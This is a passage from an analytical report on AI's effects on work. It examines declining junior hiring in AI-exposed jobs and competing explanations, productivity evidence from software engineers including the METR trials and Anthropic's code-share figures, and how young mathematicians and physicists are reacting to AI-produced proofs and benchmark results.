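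Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trend started early. In their data, exposed occupations did unusually well for young workers during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on unexposed ones by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, returning to their 2018–2019 position around November 2022 and then falling about 17 points below it. If this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years.

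The two accounts conflict less than the title of Frank and colleagues' paper implies. Unemployment claims mostly cover people who have lost a job, while the payroll gap comes from people who never got one. The LinkedIn data on first jobs end in December 2024, and much of the widening in the payroll gap came later. Something other than AI probably started the decline in hiring, and AI may have prolonged it.

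The Stanford researchers have moved towards that view. In a February update (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), they reported that the decline starts later when they control for changes at each firm, though it had reached about 16% by October 2025. According to the lab's dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and factors other than AI probably drove the earlier part. Massenkoff and McCrory's hiring rates diverge in the same year. A later start also makes more sense technically because the models of 2022 could do very little, as SIEPR points out.

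Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work AI could automate but did not change their hiring plans. This makes it less likely that employers have stopped hiring in anticipation of better models.

### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, at about the time jobs exposed to AI started to weaken. By the summer of 2023 rates had risen by more than five percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The article draws on *Looking for the Ladder*, in which the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that beginners bear most of a slowdown because employers stop recruiting and fewer people quit. Graduates need a vacancy to start work, while established workers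 can stay in the jobs they have.

Google sells AI and has an interest in not being blamed for youth unemployment, but Frank and colleagues independently found support for the argument. The narrowing gap between exposed and unexposed occupations followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. When they left the rate out of their model, there appeared to be a large negative effect on exposed workers after ChatGPT's release, but it disappeared once they let exposed occupations respond to the rate.

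Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea differently, using an existing measure of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to changes in interest rates. Allowing for these reactions barely changed the gap, because jobs that react strongly, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss a software company that stopped hiring because its investors could no longer borrow cheaply.

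Their better argument is that interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, while the gap for young workers kept widening until at least June 2026. High rates can have delayed effects, but a three-year delay with no sign of recovery is hard to explain by rates alone. For the decline before 2024, though, interest rates remain at least as plausible a cause as AI.

### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame working from home for much of the fall in junior hiring. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

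Remote work can make beginners less attractive because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from colleagues. Lambert and Schindler express this as the value of a junior employee to the firm, which in simplified form is:

value of a junior = (yearly surplus + λ × value of a senior) / (r + λ + δ)

The yearly surplus is the value of what the junior produces minus pay and the cost of supervision. λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, δ the rate at which they leave, and r the discount rate, which makes future gains count for less.

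Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior brings in a surplus of $5,000 a year and a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm. If λ is 0.25, δ is 0.20 and r is 0.05, the junior is worth (5,000 + 25,000) / 0.5, or $60,000. If remote work slows learning so that λ falls to 0.15, the junior's value drops to $50,000. It drops by the same amount if λ stays at 0.25 but AI makes the junior's routine work so cheap that the yearly surplus disappears. In either case, an economist would see only that the firm hires fewer juniors.

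The two causes are hard to separate in the data because they affect the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank high for both remote work and AI exposure, while electricians and janitors rank low for both. Across 683 occupations, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

When Lambert and Schindler considered AI alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 1.3-percentage-point fall in the junior share of new hires. When they added remote work, the estimate for AI shrank to 0.4 points, while the estimate for remote work fell only from 1.7 to 1.4. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that had not. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent record of which firms adopted AI, and they say their results do not rule out a strong effect of AI on jobs.

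Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the remote-work measure from Lambert and Schindler to their own analysis, where it made little difference. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and a seniority label derived mainly from job titles, while the payroll study used workers' ages, so a 40-year-old who retrains as a programmer counts as junior in the résumé data but not in the payroll data.

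Bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks mostly have to be at their workplace, but AI could do many of their tasks. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. Remote work is unlikely to explain this difference, though it may well explain part of the decline among software developers and consultants.

Remote work may also have made junior jobs easier for AI to take on. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke these jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines can read. Managers who used to explain a job in person had to write it down, and written instructions can be given to a model as easily as to a graduate. If Deming is right, the decline can't be neatly divided between remote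 work and AI, because some of it required both.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes a more direct test, in which the financial company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs compared firms that buy AI with firms that do not, using data on nearly 22,000 firms. Among firms that began paying for AI, the third that spent the most increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. They spent only about $33 per employee a month, which is too little to explain so much growth. Expanding firms probably both buy more software and hire more graduates. Still, nothing in the study suggests that adopting AI makes a typical firm stop recruiting beginners.

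### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes their explanation that the missing workers are not losing jobs but are "not being hired in the first place".

The estimate compares actual white-collar employment of about 31.9 million with the 33.4 million or so it would have reached if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for just under half of the gap of 1.5 million. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added had the trend continued.

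Small changes in the assumed trend greatly change the estimated shortfall. The trend extends roughly seven years beyond 2019 and puts expected white-collar employment about 4.7% above the actual level. If employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the trend even without AI, the shortfall would be about 800,000. If it would have grown about 0.7 points a year more slowly, there would be no shortfall. An ageing population or a lasting drop in demand for office services could slow growth by that much.

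The direction of the change is more certain than its size. While white-collar employment fell, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so a general shortage of work does not explain the fall. But firms hired far more people than usual during the pandemic, and the researchers name the end of that boom and higher interest rates as possible causes alongside AI. Their report's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", as listed on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, is less cautious. RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, exists to help workers through the change that AI brings and depends partly on corporate funding (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*), so it has a reason to present the problem as one of AI.

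The total also isn't broken down by age, so the report uses job advertisements instead. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the wider economy it hardly changed. This is consistent with the payroll data, but the decline is modest, and the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

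### Beginners' fear and senior workers' fear

Young people have become scarcer in occupations exposed to AI because employers have hired fewer of them. Payroll records and the household survey both show this, and a second government survey shows a gap of similar size in the office industries. It is unknown how much of the decline AI caused. The strongest reasons to suspect AI are that the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and that it is widest where people hand whole tasks to a model. But the decline began too early for AI to have started it, and the estimates become too imprecise to rule out zero once researchers account for education.

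The employment data therefore support the higher fear among early-career Claude users more than the fear among their senior colleagues. The match is not exact, because survey questions are usually about losing a job, and a 24-year-old analyst who already has one is no more likely to leave it than before. Students who hope to be hired as analysts next year have the most reason to worry, but surveys of workers don't include them.

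The number of experienced workers in exposed occupations has so far grown. In the four countries Lambert and Schindler studied, hiring of senior staff was 5% to 21% above its pre-pandemic average. Employers have not yet reduced their overall demand for these workers, but a senior engineer or lawyer may still be right that part of their skill is losing value, which headcounts cannot measure.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now sees faint signs of the same decline among workers up to age 34. Some of this was bound to happen, because people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out were about 26 to 29 by mid-2026, and those whom firms never hired are now missing from that age group's workforce. That cannot explain a decline among people aged 31 to 34, who were already in their late twenties in 2022. If employment in that group keeps falling, experience will have begun to protect workers less.

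## Software engineers: fear, output and the wider productivity figures

Records of daily work can help show whether experienced people's skills are losing value. Software is a useful case because computer programmers have the highest observed exposure to AI of any occupation. The most detailed records come from Anthropic, whose engineers build the technology and were among the first to use it.

### Fear inside an AI company

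In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

They also thought that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This extra work, about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27), included making interactive charts, building small tools and tidying badly structured code. It raises output without displacing anyone, because no colleague was going to do it.

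More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were dull or easy to check, and kept design decisions and anything that required knowledge of the organisation. This division of work was already changing between February and August 2025, when building new features grew from 14% to 37% of Claude Code use, and design and planning from 1% to 10%. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

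In the interviews, engineers worried about their skills as well as their jobs. An engineer who tracks down a bug by hand also learns how the whole system works, and misses that lesson if Claude goes straight to the bug. Engineers need coding skill to check Claude's code, but relying on Claude may erode that skill, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Some engineers deliberately practised without Claude. Others were relaxed, including one who admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if needed.

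Some did expect to become unnecessary. One spoke of coming to work each day "to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but thought AI would eventually do everything and make "me and many others irrelevant".

The study does not show how common these fears were. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, had 24 questions, none of them about losing a job. It also asked for the respondent's name, which gave staff a reason to praise their employer's product. Respondents reported productivity in bands 20 points wide, and the top band had no upper limit, so the average gain of 50% is approximate.

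### Ninety per cent of the code

Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes an amended prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company states that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. From July to September, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

That multiple had been much lower a few months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company's engineers merged into the shared codebase. The table compares the growth in code with what staff thought they had gained.

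| Period | Measure at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Average staff estimate of productivity with Claude | 1.5 times |
| March 2026 | Median staff estimate of output, compared with having no AI | About 4 times |
| April to June 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| July to September 2026 | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times |

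A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is so large that the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Claude's share of code also depends on which code is counted. The Decoder reports that the 80% figure covered production code, while Anthropic's leadership put the share above 90% with scripts and experimental code included.

The two figures in the prospectus are hard to reconcile. If total code output were 45 times its 2024 level and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, engineers would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is implausible for people who mostly direct and review. For them to write only as much by hand as before, Claude's share would have to be about 98% (44/45). Either Claude's share by volume is well above 90%, or the two figures measure code differently.

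### What lines of code leave out

Lines of code measure volume, and more code can be worse. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones improves the program but lowers the count, while an AI system that writes 5,000 lines for an unused tool raises it.

Anthropic itself called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, and thought its staff's estimate of four times was also somewhat high. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* similarly objects that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into how much faster engineers work. If an engineer used to spend one hour a day typing code and AI now does all of it, AI writes 100% of the code but saves the engineer at most an hour a day.

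O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that the success rate of builds, which automatically assemble and test proposed code changes, has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low. Although there is more code than before, less of it reaches customers. In JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), 66% of developers did not believe, or were not sure, that current metrics reflected their real contribution.

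Still, the figures are good evidence about what the job now involves. Anthropic's engineers no longer write most of the code, regardless of its value, and one employee had written none for about five months. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Code review is not safe from automation either. Claude now checks every proposed change before engineers can merge it, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. But people still choose the goals, and Anthropic does not expect that it could safely let Claude build new models without meaningful human oversight.

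### Felt speed and measured speed

Trials can, in principle, measure how much faster engineers work with AI. The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster, and on average they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

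In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). The slowdown had probably gone, but both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

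METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to join. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI saves a developer 5% of the time on half of their tasks and 80% on the other half, and all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 42.5%. A developer who submits only the first half will show a saving of 5%. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

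A reanalysis partly supports METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them a lot of time. Developers could therefore tell to some extent which tasks would benefit. But 12% is still modest, perhaps because the most promising tasks never entered the trial.

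Developers' own estimates are far higher. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question.

An invented example shows how both answers can be right. Without AI, an engineer spends three hours fixing a fault that matters to customers, and the repair is worth 10 points to the company. With AI, the repair takes one hour, and the engineer uses the other two to build a set of charts that would have taken six hours by hand but is worth only 4 points. The engineer has done nine hours' work in three, so speed has tripled, while value has risen by a factor of 1.4, from 10 points to 14.

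Even the value estimates may be inflated. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the misjudgements in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

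Working three times as fast means spending two-thirds less time on a task, while METR measured reductions of 4% to 18%. Much of that difference could come from different people, tasks and tools. METR knows of only one study that compared perceived and measured gains in the same people, its own from early 2025, so nobody knows how wide the gap is today. Neither trial covered the models of late 2026, which can do far longer tasks. Developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests they benefit from it, although the benefit could be less tiring work as well as faster work.

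### Why the gains barely show in national figures

Large gains in software have had no visible effect on the American economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* cites a survey of 4,454 chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 12% said AI had both raised revenue and lowered costs, and 56% said they were getting nothing out of it.

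Part of the explanation lies inside software companies. Dubach (2026), a commentator on technology, puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. The rest includes finding out what customers need, reviewing and testing. If coding takes a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then:

overall speed = 1 / (1 − s + s / k)

By Amdahl's law, when coding is 30% of the work, doubling its speed makes the whole process about 18% faster. Making coding 45 times as fast speeds the process up by only 42%, and instant coding would speed it up by 43%, because the other 70% of the work takes as long as before.

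AI can also review and test code, so the limit is not permanent. But faster coding can slow the other steps, for example by giving reviewers more changes to read. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* also mentions findings from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, that linked AI adoption to more frequent delivery and less stable software.

The next loss comes from the size of the profession. If software engineers produced a hypothetical 3% of a country's output and became 50% more productive, national output would rise by about 1.5%. Over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year. Growth in output per hour can easily vary that much for other reasons.

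Other occupations have gained less so far. Meng and Chen estimate that AI saves at most 2.2% of working hours across all employed Americans. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output since ChatGPT's release, it would have added roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to output growth. AlgeriaTech describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers in which two-thirds said AI saved them at most two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week.

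National accounts can also understate what engineers produce. Statisticians value software that a company writes for its own use mainly by what it cost to write. If a bank's engineers build twice as many internal tools for the same salaries, measured output hardly changes until the tools help the bank sell more or employ fewer people. Profits are also slow to rise when every competitor has the same AI tools, because customers may receive the benefit as better or cheaper software.

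Weak national productivity figures are evidence that the gains at a company like Anthropic have not yet spread through the economy, but they are poor evidence that engineers are imagining the change in their work.

### Losing the job or losing the craft

Developers outside the AI companies also hand over much of their coding to AI. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports that in an open survey of 7,258 web developers, AI generated an average of 56% of respondents' code in 2026, up from 28% a year before. According to CyberMaterial, 64% of them felt more productive, yet they ranked job displacement first among AI's risks. The other risks included military uses and damage to the environment, so the question was about AI's effects on the world, and a developer could rank displacement first while feeling safe in their own job.

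The largest recent survey points to discontent more than to fear of dismissal. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of those who answered a question about their work, 33% were unhappy, 22% were happy and 45% were "complacent", a gloomier result than the year before. Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, also reports growing distrust of what AI may do to developers' jobs. The unhappiness could have causes other than AI, such as market uncertainty, which Stack Overflow mentions.

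Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Developers who now take their questions to a chatbot may visit the site less and be less likely to see the survey, so it could miss some of the people whose work has changed most.

When questions distinguish between losing a job and a change in what it involves, far more developers expect the change. World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten developers expected their role to change further in 2026, and that four in ten said AI had already expanded their career opportunities. Developers in Hartley and colleagues' survey put their risk of losing their job to AI at 26%, which was above the average for all workers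 but still means that they typically thought they would keep their jobs.

Employers give them some reason to think so. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports that AI had a net positive effect on technical hiring of 31% in 2026, up from 26% in 2025. That figure summarizes employers' answers rather than counting new jobs, and the foundation sells technical training and certificates. It also covers all technical staff, so it is compatible with the fall in young developers' employment. Stack Overflow reports that more respondents are turning to freelance work and describes this as finding freedom, but developers also go freelance when they cannot find a permanent job.

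Skill still seems to matter in carrying out a task. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study in which 78 people used AI for tasks outside their field. They came up with ideas as well as the specialists did, but those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13% worse at carrying it out. An experienced engineer is therefore hard to replace with a novice using a chatbot, although the engineer's advantage may shrink as AI does more of the execution.

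For experienced engineers, the best-supported fear is that their job will become a different one. This has largely happened at Anthropic, where engineers who used to write code now direct and check a system that writes nearly all of it. The evidence for fearing outright job loss is stronger for beginners. Whether senior engineers lose their jobs depends on whether AI also learns to choose the goals and judge the results, and Anthropic's own engineers disagree about how long that will take.

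## Mathematicians and theoretical physicists

AI has gone further in pure mathematics and theoretical physics than in software. It now matches or beats experts at finding proofs in mathematics and doing difficult calculations in physics, the skills they spent longest acquiring. If fear of obsolescence follows real changes in professional life, it should be strong in these fields. It is strong among young mathematicians, although what has happened to academic jobs is much less clear.

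### What AI proved in 2026

In the March 2026 essay *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, a PhD student told other beginners not to worry too much about AI, but warned that the advice might not last. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the long-standing Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. Howlett writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a result like that could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier.

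On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow and carries a million-dollar prize. A month later, it released more than 700 solutions to other open problems. 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, then used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in about six weeks. A month earlier, Terence Tao, who holds the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, had guessed that humans and AI would prove it together around 2050.

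The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check succeeded, but people had not yet worked out why the proof works. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a readable guide to it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the people who prompted AI to solve open problems had no formal training in mathematics. On Autor and Thompson's account, this should lower the market value of mathematicians' skill, unless the remaining work, such as deciding which problems matter, takes more training than finding proofs did. Mathematicians disagree about whether the remaining work takes more training.

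### What young mathematicians reported

Graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD) have the most at stake. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) is a survey of both groups by three young mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They conducted it because most of the public discussion had come from famous mathematicians with secure jobs. They first wrote a questionnaire for their own department, then a longer one for everyone else.

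The second questionnaire was a Google form, open from 17 September to 8 October 2026. Colleagues at other universities sent it to department mailing lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. It drew 268 responses from almost 60 institutions. About 85% of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most worked in the United States, and most named pure mathematics as their main area.

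The questions covered career plans, the use of AI and who pays for it, its effects on research, the long-term health of mathematics, and whether departments were doing enough. The table gives the main results. The 69.9% comes from the text of the survey paper, the 76.3% from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), and the rounded figures from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

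| Question | Number who answered | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | 266 | 69.9% decreased | 9% increased |
| Effect of AI on getting a tenure-track job | 262 | 76.3% harder | 7% easier |
| Effect of AI on motivation to do research | 263 | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Enjoyment of using AI for research | 230 | 55% do not enjoy it | 31% enjoy it |

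Many respondents were paying for a tool they disliked. Of the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, about 112 (62%) used their own money. Universities or departments paid for 23%, advisers or research groups paid for 20%, and AI companies gave free access to 12%. Respondents could choose more than one answer. 凤凰网 reports that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month from their stipends on the most expensive ChatGPT plan. But the questionnaire asked about models and payment separately, so an adviser may have paid for some of those plans.

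Respondents said they were spending the money to keep up. One would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressured to because competitors were working faster. Another feared a job market split between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't.

The survey also asked about a future in which mathematicians mainly do "proof digestion", which means giving talks, writing survey articles and helping people in other ways to understand proofs that a computer has already checked. More than half would not want that career, according to 凤凰网. Yet respondents most often named deep understanding and beauty as what they love about mathematics, ahead of solving problems. Several explained in their comments that they understand a subject by struggling with it. One wrote of an AI-produced proof, "I know the proof is correct, but I don't know why it is correct."

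### How much the 70% shows

Headlines overstated the main result. 凤凰网 announced that AI had made 70% of graduate students think of quitting. Respondents reported only whether their chance of continuing had gone up or down. A student whose chance fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose chance fell to 10%, and both may still apply for postdocs. The question did not mention AI, although the previous one did, so worries about research budgets could also have contributed.

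As with any survey that people choose to answer, unhappy people may have been more likely to reply. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people received the link. If young mathematicians who had become less likely to stay replied at twice the rate of everyone else, their true share would be about 54%. If they replied at three times the rate, it would be about 44%, which is still a large minority. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and say their own views may have shaped the questions and the choice of people to contact.

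The survey's timing also matters. It opened nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when the shock was fresh. Almost all replies arrived before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, and all arrived before the Riemann proof. A survey in December could find respondents calmer or more frightened.

News coverage alone probably did not cause this fear. Mathematicians can see AI's work directly when they read its proof of a conjecture in their own field, whereas a paralegal who reads that AI will replace lawyers learns little about whether it can do a paralegal's work. Of 264 respondents, 86 said they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and 6 said they would be very happy. Some described collaborators whose papers had lost their value when AI reached the same result.

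People who say they intend to leave may not do so, and the researchers can't find out who did because the form was anonymous. One respondent thought AI would probably force them out eventually but planned "to ignore this and proceed with math for now". Another was waiting to see whether the profession found a way to live with AI, and would leave if it didn't. Many people with mathematics PhDs took jobs outside universities long before AI could prove theorems, so even a count of departures would need to be compared with earlier years.

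### Grief, protest and enthusiasm among established mathematicians

Senior mathematicians have reacted in very different ways. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026) reports that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in early August to discuss what would be left for humans to do. After the Navier–Stokes result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not expect anyone ever to need him to prove a theorem again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes grief, confusion and fear in many other responses.

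Two days after the announcement, the number theorist Ken Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley, that they might be entering a profession that would not exist. They responded with anger and many questions. Ono had left academia for Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. He knows the technology well, but his company benefits if people believe that AI will transform mathematics.

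On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that mathematics exists to advance "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as to solve problems, and that the "mass production" of proofs by AI endangers the human culture behind mathematics. Tao signed a few months after appearing in a promotional video for OpenAI, Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. More than 7,200 mathematicians added their names within days, according to 凤凰网.

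The declaration is mainly a complaint about what AI companies are trying to achieve. The signatories have little reason to fear for their own jobs. The Riemann proof supports their distinction between solving and understanding, since a computer confirmed it before anyone could explain it. It is harder to say whether understanding will remain a human speciality, because someone who needs an explanation of 17 million lines of code may ask an AI for that too.

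Some young mathematicians found the declaration unhelpful. One survey respondent was tired of tenured professors "pontificating about the value of mathematical understanding" while doing nothing for the next generation. Another doubted that anyone would pay for proof digestion on a large scale, and suspected that the idea came mostly from people with tenure. This objection is strong because society may value understanding and still pay fewer people to provide it.

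Other mathematicians welcome the tools. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for "this stage in my career" and describes using it to prove new theorems and write software. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields Medal winner, called the Riemann proof a good omen. He expects mathematics to become more like an experimental science, in which a machine may supply the answer first and people then look for the reasons and choose the next question. He thinks human taste in problems will be the hardest thing to replace.

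In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that AI will redirect mathematicians without making them obsolete. They want universities to stop treating papers as decisive evidence of ability and to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. One survey respondent told senior colleagues, who had proved their ability before AI arrived, that a committee can no longer tell from a young applicant's papers how much of the work the applicant could have done alone. The changes Etingof and Gerovitch propose would help with this problem.

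This may explain much of the difference in mood between generations. An established mathematician with a permanent job can treat AI as help with problems they already want to solve. A student still has to use proofs to show that they deserve a job, and proofs are now weaker evidence of that. The split is not complete, since some survey respondents were excited by what they could now learn, and one hoped that AI would end the pressure to publish constantly.

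### Fifty unpublished problems in physics

Around the spring of 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected. He and colleagues including Chandra and Mahajan then collected 50 such problems from specialists in different branches of theoretical physics. Each problem had an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and, as far as they knew, unavailable online.

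A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own papers. In one example, the solver has to find a published calculation about a black hole in five dimensions, rework the equations for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them. This took an author of the original paper about a day.

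Chandra and colleagues gave the problems, without hints, to five AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them run programs and use other tools. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved.

| Agent's model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
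| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra's first score with web search was lower, at nearly 90%. When the researchers asked Astra to study the human solutions and find its mistakes, it argued that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts found and corrected subtle errors in their own work, which raised Astra's score to 49 problems. The last problem, which no agent solved, depended partly on a play on words in the question. Astra's average cost was less than $3 a problem.

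The researchers ran each agent only once on each version of the test, so differences of two or three problems may be due to chance. Some experts had also used AI to solve the problems they contributed, so parts of the answers could have reached an AI company beforehand. But neither weakness comes close to explaining 49 correct answers. Astra's score without web search suggests that it has memorised much of the research literature.

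The benchmark tests calculation, which is one part of a physicist's work. Physicists must first build a theory, ask an interesting question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. Raju and his co-authors say that, in their experience, current agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to a simpler question when the first proves too hard. They admit that they have not measured this.

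AI also does much worse on problems that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests it on 82 unresolved questions from mathematics and theoretical physics, and Astra's average score was 14%, or about 11 problems. Four AI models graded the answers without a reference solution, so some of the grades may be wrong. Although 14% is far below 98%, each correct answer would solve a problem that human experts had not.

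Physicists who use AI describe it as a very capable assistant. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty answers in the benchmark, runs agents around the clock. He also sends Astra one of his old papers each day, and it returns comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free. A Turkish physicist said that Claude had reproduced the core of his PhD thesis in ten hours, work that had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations.

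### Training students on problems that AI can solve

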